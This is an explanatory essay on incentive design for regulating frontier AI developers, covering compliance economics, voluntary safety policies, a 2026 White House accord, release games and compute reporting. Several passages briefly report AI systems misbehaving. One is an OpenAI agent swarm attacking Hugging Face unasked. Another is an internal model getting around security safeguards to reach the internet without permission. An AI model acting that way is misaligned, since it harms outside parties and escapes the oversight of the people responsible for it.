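# Incentive design for regulating frontier AI development

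## How incentives differ from stated principles

Incentive design for AI regulation means choosing fines, rewards, liability rules, insurance terms and contracts so that acting safely is in a company's interest. These companies are mostly frontier developers, the handful of firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. That threshold changes with every major release, so lawmakers usually rely on measurable substitutes, either the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue or spending.

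By 2019, industry and civil society had issued 84 statements of AI principles, according to Hadfield (2026) in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, and frontier developers have since added their own safety policies. A company can easily keep a principle that fits its business plan, but keeping it is harder when that means a late release or a lost customer. Incentive design aims to change the company's calculation in those cases.

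### Principle, rule, incentive, prohibition

Suppose a government wants developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. It can state a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" (an example from Schuett and colleagues), which sets the aim and lets developers decide how to meet it. It can write a specific rule that requires developers to test every model for listed capabilities, following a set protocol. It can create an incentive by fining developers that skip the test or by buying only from those that run it. Or it can prohibit release until an official has approved the model.

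Principles and rules both describe conduct, at different levels of detail, but neither supplies a reason to comply. Even under a prohibition, a developer can ask what would happen if it went ahead anyway. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Brundage distinguishes between standards, which spell out what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives, which give the leading developers a reason to meet those standards, and evidence, which lets outsiders check that they do. He prefers a US federal law that fines violators of a specific set of standards and encourages companies to report their mistakes honestly. He lists other possible incentives, including purchasing requirements, investors' checks before large loans, insurers' criteria, consumer ratings and conditions on the import of restricted chips. He would use several together, partly because a company that is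 indifferent to its insurance premium may still worry about a lawsuit.

### Why care falls short

An *external harm* is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning sells more drinks but keeps its neighbours awake. Similarly, if a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the harm falls on patients who neither bought nor sold the model. Their losses do not appear in the developer's accounts unless a law makes the developer bear them.

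*Information asymmetry* means that one party knows something relevant that the other does not, as when the seller of a used car knows about the gearbox. The gap is unusually wide in frontier AI. Hadfield points out that researchers and regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and predict its behaviour from public science, but academics cannot reproduce the largest models or the methods behind them because trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements protect them. Governments know largely what the companies have chosen to disclose. The companies' own knowledge is also limited, because nobody yet has a scientific account of why these models work or which abilities will appear as they grow.

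*Moral hazard* is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. People who hire a car with full damage cover park it in tighter spaces. A developer that expects its insurer or the taxpayer to pay for an accident similarly has less reason to prevent one.

A person is *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay for the full harm they might cause. If an uninsured driver with $500 in the bank hits a new sports car, the court may award the owner the whole repair bill, but the owner will collect only $500. The driver therefore has no financial reason to fear a large accident more than a small one. Frontier developers are rich by ordinary standards, but a catastrophe could cost more than any of them is worth.

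### The compliance condition

These ideas meet in one inequality. A profit-seeking firm complies when

k < p(F + L)

where k is the cost of complying, p the chance that someone detects the violation and sanctions it, F the fine, and L the firm's other losses, such as departing customers and legal fees. The right-hand side is the loss the firm should expect, on average, from not complying.

Suppose a safety test costs a firm $4 million. If the firm skips the test and is caught, it pays a $20 million fine and loses another $10 million from the scandal. When the regulator catches one violator in five, the expected loss from skipping is 0.2 × (20 + 10) = $6 million, more than the test costs, so the firm runs it. If the regulator loses most of its inspectors and catches only one violator in a hundred, the expected loss drops to $300,000. If the legislature then doubles the fine, the expected loss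 rises to $500,000, still an eighth of the cost of the test.

| Chance of detection and sanction (p) | Expected loss, $20m fine | Expected loss, $40m fine | Fine at which complying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $6m | $10m | $10m |
| 0.05 | $1.5m | $2.5m | $70m |
| 0.01 | $0.3m | $0.5m | $390m |

The last column comes from rearranging the condition to show that the fine has to exceed k/p − L. Each extra dollar of fine adds only p dollars to the expected loss, so the fine needed grows without limit as p approaches zero. Long before p reaches zero, the fine exceeds what the firm can pay, a problem known as judgment-proofness. A firm worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, so a $390 million fine deters it no more than a $100 million fine would.

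*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) states the condition in this form and applies it to India's data protection law. If compliance costs 10 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), the maximum fine is 250 crore and the reputational loss is 100 crore, a firm should comply whenever the probability of detection, p, exceeds about 0.03. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the penalty. Its inputs are illustrative and the law is not about frontier AI, so only the reasoning carries over. For a frontier developer, the compliance cost, k, may include months of delay, which could make it very large.

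In their version, p is the chance that a breach happens multiplied by the chance that the authorities then detect and punish it. If penalties apply only after harm occurs, p stays low even with a perfect investigator, because harm is rare. A regulator can avoid this problem by inspecting precautions instead. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 safeguards and spots a defect in an inspected safeguard 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given defect is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69, over three annual audits. For AI models, the 80% is the doubtful figure. If the auditor's tests caught only one in five defects in the inspected safeguards, the three-year chance would fall to about 0.22.

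The condition describes a firm that cares only about money and can estimate p. Some founders and employees of AI companies care about safety for its own sake, and staff who would resign over a broken promise add to L. How much such motives affect a company's behavior is partly an empirical question, and two cases from 2026 bear on it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, once a model passed a given capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the central pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes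 the original wording, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when capabilities outpaced safety procedures.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that are "not hard commitments", and the company will publicly grade itself against them. The revision also added duties, chiefly to publish a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

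In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) cited thresholds that had proved far more ambiguous than expected, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone. Firstpost reports a company statement that also mentioned "heightened competition". The pledge never carried a fine and no outside body could enforce it, so only concern for its reputation held Anthropic to it. Anthropic kept the pledge in May 2025, when it activated its third-level safeguards at what it describes as reasonable cost, but dropped it when it foresaw a much higher cost of compliance (k in the condition). No pause was due at that point, and Anthropic says the situation it feared had not arisen.

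Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. If so, the original pledge was a mistake as well as a burden, and the remedy is an obligation on every developer. Anthropic writes in the policy that its recommendations would probably be best implemented by third parties governing all the relevant developers. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any such commitment from an AI company as worthless.

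Stated principles can influence what companies do. Anthropic says its voluntary safety policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The claim about filters is Anthropic's own, but the other companies' adoption is on the public record. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. However, the policy could not bind Anthropic. The company lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026 and, whatever their merits, it needed no one else's consent to issue them.

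### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess it again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

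The accord is fairly specific for a one-page document, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step. The president called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement before the text was released, and the text did not settle it. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

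So F is zero. The effective p is low too, because the auditor reports to the company's own board, and outsiders may never hear of a failure. The remaining deterrents are embarrassment and the possibility of legislation. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

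The administration has since taken some steps to implement the accord. In mid-October, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that its AI task force had adopted a charter. The task force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, which is softer language than the rest.

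Deadlines help a little. Nobody can show that a company has broken an undated promise to hire an auditor, but if the deadline is 1 January, anyone can ask for the auditor's name that day. This makes a broken promise more likely to be exposed and more embarrassing when it is. A deadline does not create a penalty, however, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described the accord as nonbinding on 4 December, before any of the deadlines had arrived.

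### The case for principles

Governments that want to replace principles with detailed rules and heavy fines may not know which rules to write. When Anthropic drafted its first policy, in 2023, large language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long sequences of actions on their own. A 2023 statute that required tests for harmful chat replies would have missed most of what now worries people, and developers could have passed every test in it.

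Schuett and colleagues describe a trade-off between specific rules and high-level principles. Rules give developers more certainty than principles and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator is unsure which behaviour would serve its purpose. Most requirements fall between the two, and the right level of detail can differ from one safety practice to the next. They recommend starting by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules where the practice is already clear. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers comply, and that regulatory capacity be built urgently. The regime should then probably become more rule-based as knowledge accumulates.

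Mandating these principles makes them legal duties, and someone outside the company checks performance. The accord has an outside auditor but no legal duty or regulator. Principles and rules are two ways of writing a standard, and either can come with or without a sanction. The choice still affects the compliance condition, because a regulator can prove the breach of a precise rule more easily than the breach of a duty to be "safe". A vague duty therefore lowers p unless close supervision raises it again, so supervision is essential to this proposal.

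Schuett and colleagues' argument rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if these do not hold. They assume that risks are poorly understood and changing fast; that many safety practices are still immature; that developers are best placed to improve them; that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest; that regulators lack expertise and information; that regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules; and that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Anthropic's experience supports the first two. It defined its early safety levels in detail, left the later ones largely blank, and in version 3.0 replaced the levels in its industry recommendations with a demand that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. Even with full access to its own models, the company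 moved from rules towards principles, and it concedes the drawback that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

The pair of assumptions about regulators is less convincing. An official who knows too little to write a testing protocol may also know too little to recognise a bad safety argument. Assessment may still be easier, because a rule-writer has to anticipate every future model, while an assessor only has to examine the current one and can demand more evidence. But the developer holds that evidence, and the assessor needs access to it.

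Hadfield proposes a first step that relies less on the regulator's judgment. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose the scale and sources of training, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. Models would not have to pass a test. The government would penalize developers for incomplete or fraudulent disclosure and businesses for buying unregistered models, so a developer that didn't register would lose its customers. An agency without expertise could enforce this narrow rule, and buyers would do much of the checking.

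## Deciding whose behaviour to change

Hadfield's registration scheme targets one decision, whether to tell the government about a model, and two parties, the developer and the businesses that buy from it. Any incentive tool needs a target about as narrow, so that an inspector can identify when a company has broken the rule. A legislator who wants "safer AI companies" could therefore fine a company for releasing a model before finishing the tests, but not for failing to be safer in general.

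The designer therefore starts by naming the decision, and then the person or body that makes it. Job titles vary, so the middle column below is only a first guess to check at each company.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Do customers reward care? |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on safety research | Chief executive and board | Only where it also improves the product |
| How long to test before release | Executive in charge of the launch | For everyday errors, yes; for rare disasters, hardly |
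| How well to guard the model against theft | Head of security | They care more about their own data |
| How to use a new model inside the company | Research managers | No, they never see it |
| When to release | Chief executive | They often reward speed |
| What to disclose about tests and incidents | Chief executive and lawyers | Some business customers do |

A regulatory tool is wasted if it encourages precautions that developers already take to win customers. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, advise regulators to specify the exact market failure and explain why market incentives make it worse. In their example, a regulator worries about AI that nobody can control precisely, but competing firms may make their models more controllable anyway to sell a better coding assistant. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance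 Work?*, makes a similar point about hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Unreliability slows the adoption of these models in finance, so a developer that fixes it stands to win a lot of business. Trout expects the market to neglect the prevention of rare disasters that would harm outsiders, because it wins few customers.

### The company, the model or the use

A law also has to specify who it covers. It can attach duties to a company, to a model with certain characteristics, or to a use, such as sorting job applications. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for attaching them to the company.

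Their main example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a later amendment added the requirement that training cost at least $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more time on them, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting operations is also difficult, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Developers have an incentive to favour whichever answers keep them below the threshold.

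A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, and it is especially harmful while the public depends on developers to find out what their models can do. Model-based duties also miss dangers elsewhere in the company, such as a foreign government stealing an unpublished training method or an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

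Rules on use, by contrast, reach too many people. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected someone's access to jobs, credit and similar services. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little about a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Legislators also have to foresee how AI will be used. Bryan and Teodoridis observe that the 2021 first draft of the EU's AI Act was over 100 pages long and did not mention large language models.

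The company-based alternative would impose duties on any developer that spent more than a set amount on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest $1 billion as an illustration. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills stay the same after they leave the factory. A covered developer might report on new capabilities and its precautions at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to bring a large jump in capability, so the law would not have to define a "new model". The law could also target the people who make decisions, for example by requiring a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

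A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already treat such subsidiaries as one firm, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. A spending threshold is also harder to avoid honestly, since the firm has to give up research it wants to do, whereas a firm near a computing threshold may only have to change how it counts its computation.

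They admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from cheap models, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack. If models well behind the frontier could one day help someone build a biological weapon, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger. But they maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, rejects the comparison with banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it cannot escape its supervisor. An AI developer could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its models for anyone to run. The objection applies equally to model-based duties, because a developer that leaves takes its models with it. It applies less to rules on use, since the hospital or employer using the model stays where it is. Developers also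 have a reason not to publish their best models, because they would lose much of the revenue from them. Koonin would still require developers operating in the United States to document their models' capabilities, test findings and incidents for a government body. He accepts supervision of companies as a source of domestic accountability but denies that it can restrain development worldwide.

Rules on testing, security and internal use are better aimed at the company, because those decisions concern its whole operation. Rules on use still suit dangers that depend on the setting, such as those of using AI in a hospital. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow a mixed approach, in which training a single model above the computing threshold brings the whole company under the law.

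### What pulls developers away from care

Trout lists the pressures that push a frontier developer away from the level of care that is best for society. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and argues that insurers can correct several of these pressures, so he has an interest in finding them, though his employer did not fund the research. He used to treat judgment-proofness as the main problem but now thinks other pressures matter at least as much.

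Trout has the most evidence on the race for market share. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at $80 billion, about 800 times its revenue. Investors who pay that much are assuming a huge market. A start-up that is quickly spending its cash must also keep growing to keep its backers, and a rival's lead threatens it sooner than an unlikely disaster does. Trout acknowledges that in theory a race can raise or lower spending on safety, depending on how much safety research earns compared with other research. As evidence that this race lowers it, he cites press reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. He adds that OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control superhuman systems, and that 70% of machine-learning experts in a survey wanted safety research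 to have higher priority.

The press reports directly concern testing time. The survey is weaker evidence, because it records what researchers think should happen. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased decision-making. Trout infers that companies especially neglect catastrophic risks, but a difference in question wording is weak support for that conclusion. Less competition would not necessarily help, either. Bryan and Teodoridis describe work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which fierce competition makes it harder for a conscientious firm to sell a safer but slightly worse product, but also reduces the profit the firm gives up by trying.

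Rivals can also copy safety research, so the developer that discovers a technique pays the whole cost and its competitors can use the result. Trout relies on a general finding that ideas and software spill over to other firms more than physical assets do. He has no figures for what developers spend on such research, and says only that we should "strongly suspect" that they do too little of the exploratory kind. Companies do invest in methods that also improve the product, such as training chatbots on human ratings of their answers. Koonin, who opposes most regulation of AI development, agrees that the market undersupplies interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Developers hold back because they cannot keep the benefit to themselves, and a fine would not change that, so public grants are the more natural tool.

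Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging evidence came out, other owners pressed for a settlement. The industry also set up an institute that inspects plants and issues report cards, backed by the federal regulator's power to revoke licences. Trout thinks AI developers face the same temptation to cut corners and let competitors share the disgrace, but he concedes that he is arguing by analogy because there has been no comparable AI accident.

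A smaller incident has happened since he wrote. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. So at least one rival saw the failure as a problem for the whole industry. However, the nuclear plant owners organised only after their accident, so a shared reputation may make developers careful too late.

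The expectation of a government rescue is mostly conjecture. A rescue would require a disaster large enough to force the government to step in and an industry too important to let fail. Trout considers the first condition met and the second increasingly likely. But his one test case, the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, is evidence against a rescue. He found, from what he calls a cursory look, that the companies responsible received little charity, though they did rely on the government's emergency services. He notes that an accident bad enough to turn the public against AI might bring harsh regulation instead of a bailout.

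Trout's evidence for overconfidence comes from studies of technology founders in general, who tend to be more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than other people. He has no measurements of the people who run AI companies. Some of them sound worried about the danger, and Trout himself cites Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. But a founder can take the danger seriously and still overrate their own company's ability to handle it.

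Even a small chance of error adds up when each developer decides alone. Suppose five well-meaning developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A fine does little to prevent honest mistakes like this. Sharing test results before release, or giving an outsider a say in the decision, would do more.

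### A release game

The race for market share is easier to analyse as a game between two developers, A and B. Each has a new model and can delay it for further testing or release it now. The numbers are invented and show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's listed first.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A releases | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B delays, A gets 8 by delaying and 10 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 3 by delaying and 6 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way. So even if neither is reckless, both release and get 6 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had delayed.

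Suppose a regulator imposes an expected penalty of x on any developer that releases without the extra testing. If B delays, A earns 8 by delaying and 10 − x by releasing, so it delays if x is above 2. If B releases, A earns 3 by delaying and 6 − x by releasing, so it delays only if x is above 3. So an expected penalty above 3 makes delaying the better choice whatever the rival does.

In the compliance condition, the cost of complying, k, is 2 when the rival waits and 3 when it does not. The penalty is an expected value, so if the regulator catches one early release in four, the fine and other losses together must exceed 12 to outweigh the cost of 3.

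With a penalty between 2 and 3, each developer prefers to do what it expects the other to do. At 2.5, for example, A prefers to delay if it expects B to delay (8 against 7.5) and to release if it expects B to release (3.5 against 3). Mutual delay and mutual release are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer believes about the other. A trustworthy outside observer who could confirm that B was still testing would help the regulator as much as a larger fine.

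Developers also face this choice more than once. Suppose they play the original game repeatedly, without any penalty, and each threatens to release early in every later round if the other does so once. Releasing early then gains a developer 2 in the current round and loses it 2 in every later one. The developer has no net gain if it values each round at least half as much as the one before and expects its rival to notice. The threat might be enough to prevent early release in an ordinary industry. But Trout points out that AI leaders describe the race to build human-level AI as one that could decide humanity's future, and a company that expects a final winner has little reason to fear retaliation in later rounds.

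If the penalty of 4 applies only to A, because B operates in another country, A delays and gets 3 while B releases and gets 10. Koonin has this outcome in mind when he objects to rules that slow Western developers without slowing others equally. Another assumption in the game is that the two developers gain by waiting together. If joint delay were worth only 5 to each, they would have no reason to agree to it, however much the public might benefit, and only a penalty or a reward would produce it.

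### The 2026 pauses

Developers facing these payoffs would favour slowing down together but refuse to slow down alone. Their leaders' statements in September 2026 largely fit this pattern. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's). He left limits on the rate of progress to agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is roughly the outcome worth 8 to each player.

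Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release. A pact on release dates would not address Amodei's first worry, that models now help to build their successors, because that happens inside the company.

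Statements like these are weak evidence, though, because even a player that intends to release its model benefits from persuading its rival to wait. The companies' actions are more informative, and they fit the game less well. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports the company's claim that the pause hurt its competitive position. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was postponing pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also gives January as the earliest start. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day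 wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors.

No law required either pause, and neither company waited for a rival to go first. One explanation is that delaying alone hurt them less than it does in the game. After its incident, OpenAI risked another breach by continuing, so it had less to gain from doing so. Anthropic's delay was for at least six weeks, at a stage that customers never see. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, and that the company had raised $81.3 billion in a share offering less than two weeks earlier. Another explanation is that the people in charge care about safety for its own sake. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody outside the companies has measured how much the pauses hurt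 them.

Anthropic's record suggests that it is more willing to wait when waiting sets it back less. In February it gave up its pledge to pause whenever safeguards fell short, and in November it accepted a delay whose length it chose itself. It said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, and an extension would be a harder test of its willingness to wait alone.

Neither company expects its rivals to follow unprompted. OpenAI asked for common standards so that developers that take longer over testing and security do not lose out to faster ones. Amodei wrote in November that only law could ensure wide compliance. Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree on voluntarily, and Amodei concedes that some useful coordination would need government support. If a government permitted such an agreement and required evaluators who could confirm each company's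 compliance, it could use a smaller penalty than if it had to deter each developer separately.

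## Who holds the technical information

To penalise a developer for releasing a model before testing is finished, a regulator has to find out that the tests were incomplete. The developer knows this, and some of its employees may know it in more detail than their managers. Suppliers and customers know other details. An outsider whose systems the model damages may notice a failure before the developer does. The last column of the table lists options for a legislature or a regulator, though many regulators have few of these options.

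| Holder | Can observe | Cannot observe | Reasons to stay silent or shade the truth | Route for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's research and security teams | Training runs, test results, logs, failed safeguards | Rivals' results; why a model behaves as it does | Launch dates, trade secrets, fear of lawsuits | Mandatory filings, inspections |
| Individual employees | Daily practice, shortcuts, internal disagreements | Projects outside their own team | Jobs, shares, confidentiality agreements | Protected disclosure, private interviews |
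| Cloud and chip suppliers | Chips sold or rented, hours of use, power drawn | What the computation was for | The developer is a huge customer | Record-keeping duties, export licences |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever their contract opens to them | Anything outside the agreed scope | They need the developer to invite them back | A right to the unredacted report |
| Government testing institutes | Models that developers submit; secret intelligence on threats | Models that developers keep back | Access often depends on goodwill | A legal right to test; agreements between agencies |
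| Business customers | Failures in their own use | Training, safeguards, other customers' failures | Embarrassment, their own liability | Existing regulators of banks, hospitals and so on |
| Insurers | Application forms, claims | Whatever the applicant leaves out | Client confidentiality; claims data helps rivals set prices | Insurance supervisors' powers over records |
| Victims | The harm, its timing, traces on their own systems | Often, whose system caused it | Reputation, pending lawsuits | Incident reports, court-ordered disclosure |

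California and other jurisdictions now require safety frameworks, which put some of a developer's knowledge in writing. An official who reads OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* learns which procedures OpenAI has adopted, but needs logs, test records or a witness to find out whether staff followed them before a particular launch.

Employees are the most likely witnesses, but they have a lot to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Even if OpenAI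 is right, employees who cannot tell which conversations are allowed will probably avoid all of them. Whistleblower protection does less for someone who only wants to answer an evaluator's question than for someone who has decided to report wrongdoing.

Government institutes can combine access to a developer's model with knowledge the developer lacks, such as intelligence about weapons programmes. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, note that some developers voluntarily promised the UK government "early or priority access" to models. They propose that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments, because those details are commercially sensitive. Risk assessments, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of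 their own, which would give secretive companies a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues, three of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, admit that safety information can also be commercially sensitive. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions reduces risk but also improves the product.

Business customers see failures that a developer's tests miss, but ordinary access to a model provides limited information. Hadfield gives the example of an auditor who sends prompts to a chatbot to find out whether it encourages self-harm. The auditor cannot tell how often real users write such prompts, which filters shaped the replies, or whether the developer has changed the model since. An insurer can ask about all of this before it writes a policy, but it has to rely largely on the applicant's answers.

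### What compute records can and cannot show

Compute is easy to verify because buying it leaves records with several parties. To hide a rental of 100,000 chips, a developer would have to falsify its own contracts, invoices and electricity bills and persuade other companies to falsify theirs. Some of this information is already public. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, its draft prospectus disclosed plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi). Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller providers.

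An official can use such records to estimate how much computation a developer could have done. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer keeps them 40% busy for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is three times the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. If the developer has reported only one training run of 10²⁶ operations, the official can ask how it used the chips the rest of the time.

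An invoice for computing doesn't show how the developer used it. The use may have been innocent, such as serving customers or running dozens of small experiments. A cloud provider may be able to narrow the possibilities from patterns of use, but it has reasons not to look closely. Google and Amazon both sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Google also competes with it. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to question, so an official would have to start from the sale of the chips.

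Officials can learn less about a model from even an exact compute figure than they once could. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains that governments came to rely on compute because pretraining needs scarce chips and energy that officials can trace, and because researchers had found that they could roughly forecast a model's performance from the compute and data used to train it. But developers can now improve models in other ways too, as they did with o1. Caputo suggests that officials also monitor data, the computing used to run models, and improvements in algorithms, although algorithmic improvements leave no purchase records.

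He wrote this in January 2025, relying partly on press reports that the latest large pretraining runs had disappointed, and he acknowledged that others disagreed. His point about measurement holds either way, because a count of pretraining compute leaves out whatever a developer adds later.

Interpreting other facts takes an insider, or someone with an insider's access. Anyone can confirm that a developer has a filter against requests for help with weapons, but to judge whether it would stop a determined chemist, a tester has to know how it works, try to get round it, and recognise a dangerous answer. It is harder still for outsiders to see how a company uses a model before release, because they can't buy the product or ask its customers. A regulator can therefore automatically fine a developer for a missing or false compute figure, but would have to pay for expert judgement before penalising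 one for a weak filter.

### What a register would add

Hadfield first proposed her register of frontier models in 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available, because governments lacked knowledge of models beyond that point. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that threshold.

Much of what developers would disclose is already in writing, but no official has it all in one place. The register's staff could compare every developer's entries and see how the whole field was moving. If one company reported that its model had a dangerous ability, the staff could ask the other companies whether they had tested for it. The government would keep the entries confidential, as it does tax returns, so a developer could not refuse to disclose on the ground that rivals would read them. An entry would also record what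 the developer claimed to know on a given date, which could matter in court if the model later caused harm.

The penalty for buying unregistered models would also let the government stop a model's sales by suspending its registration. Companies using the model would then have to stop, wherever its developer was based. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check the model's registration each time it sends a request.

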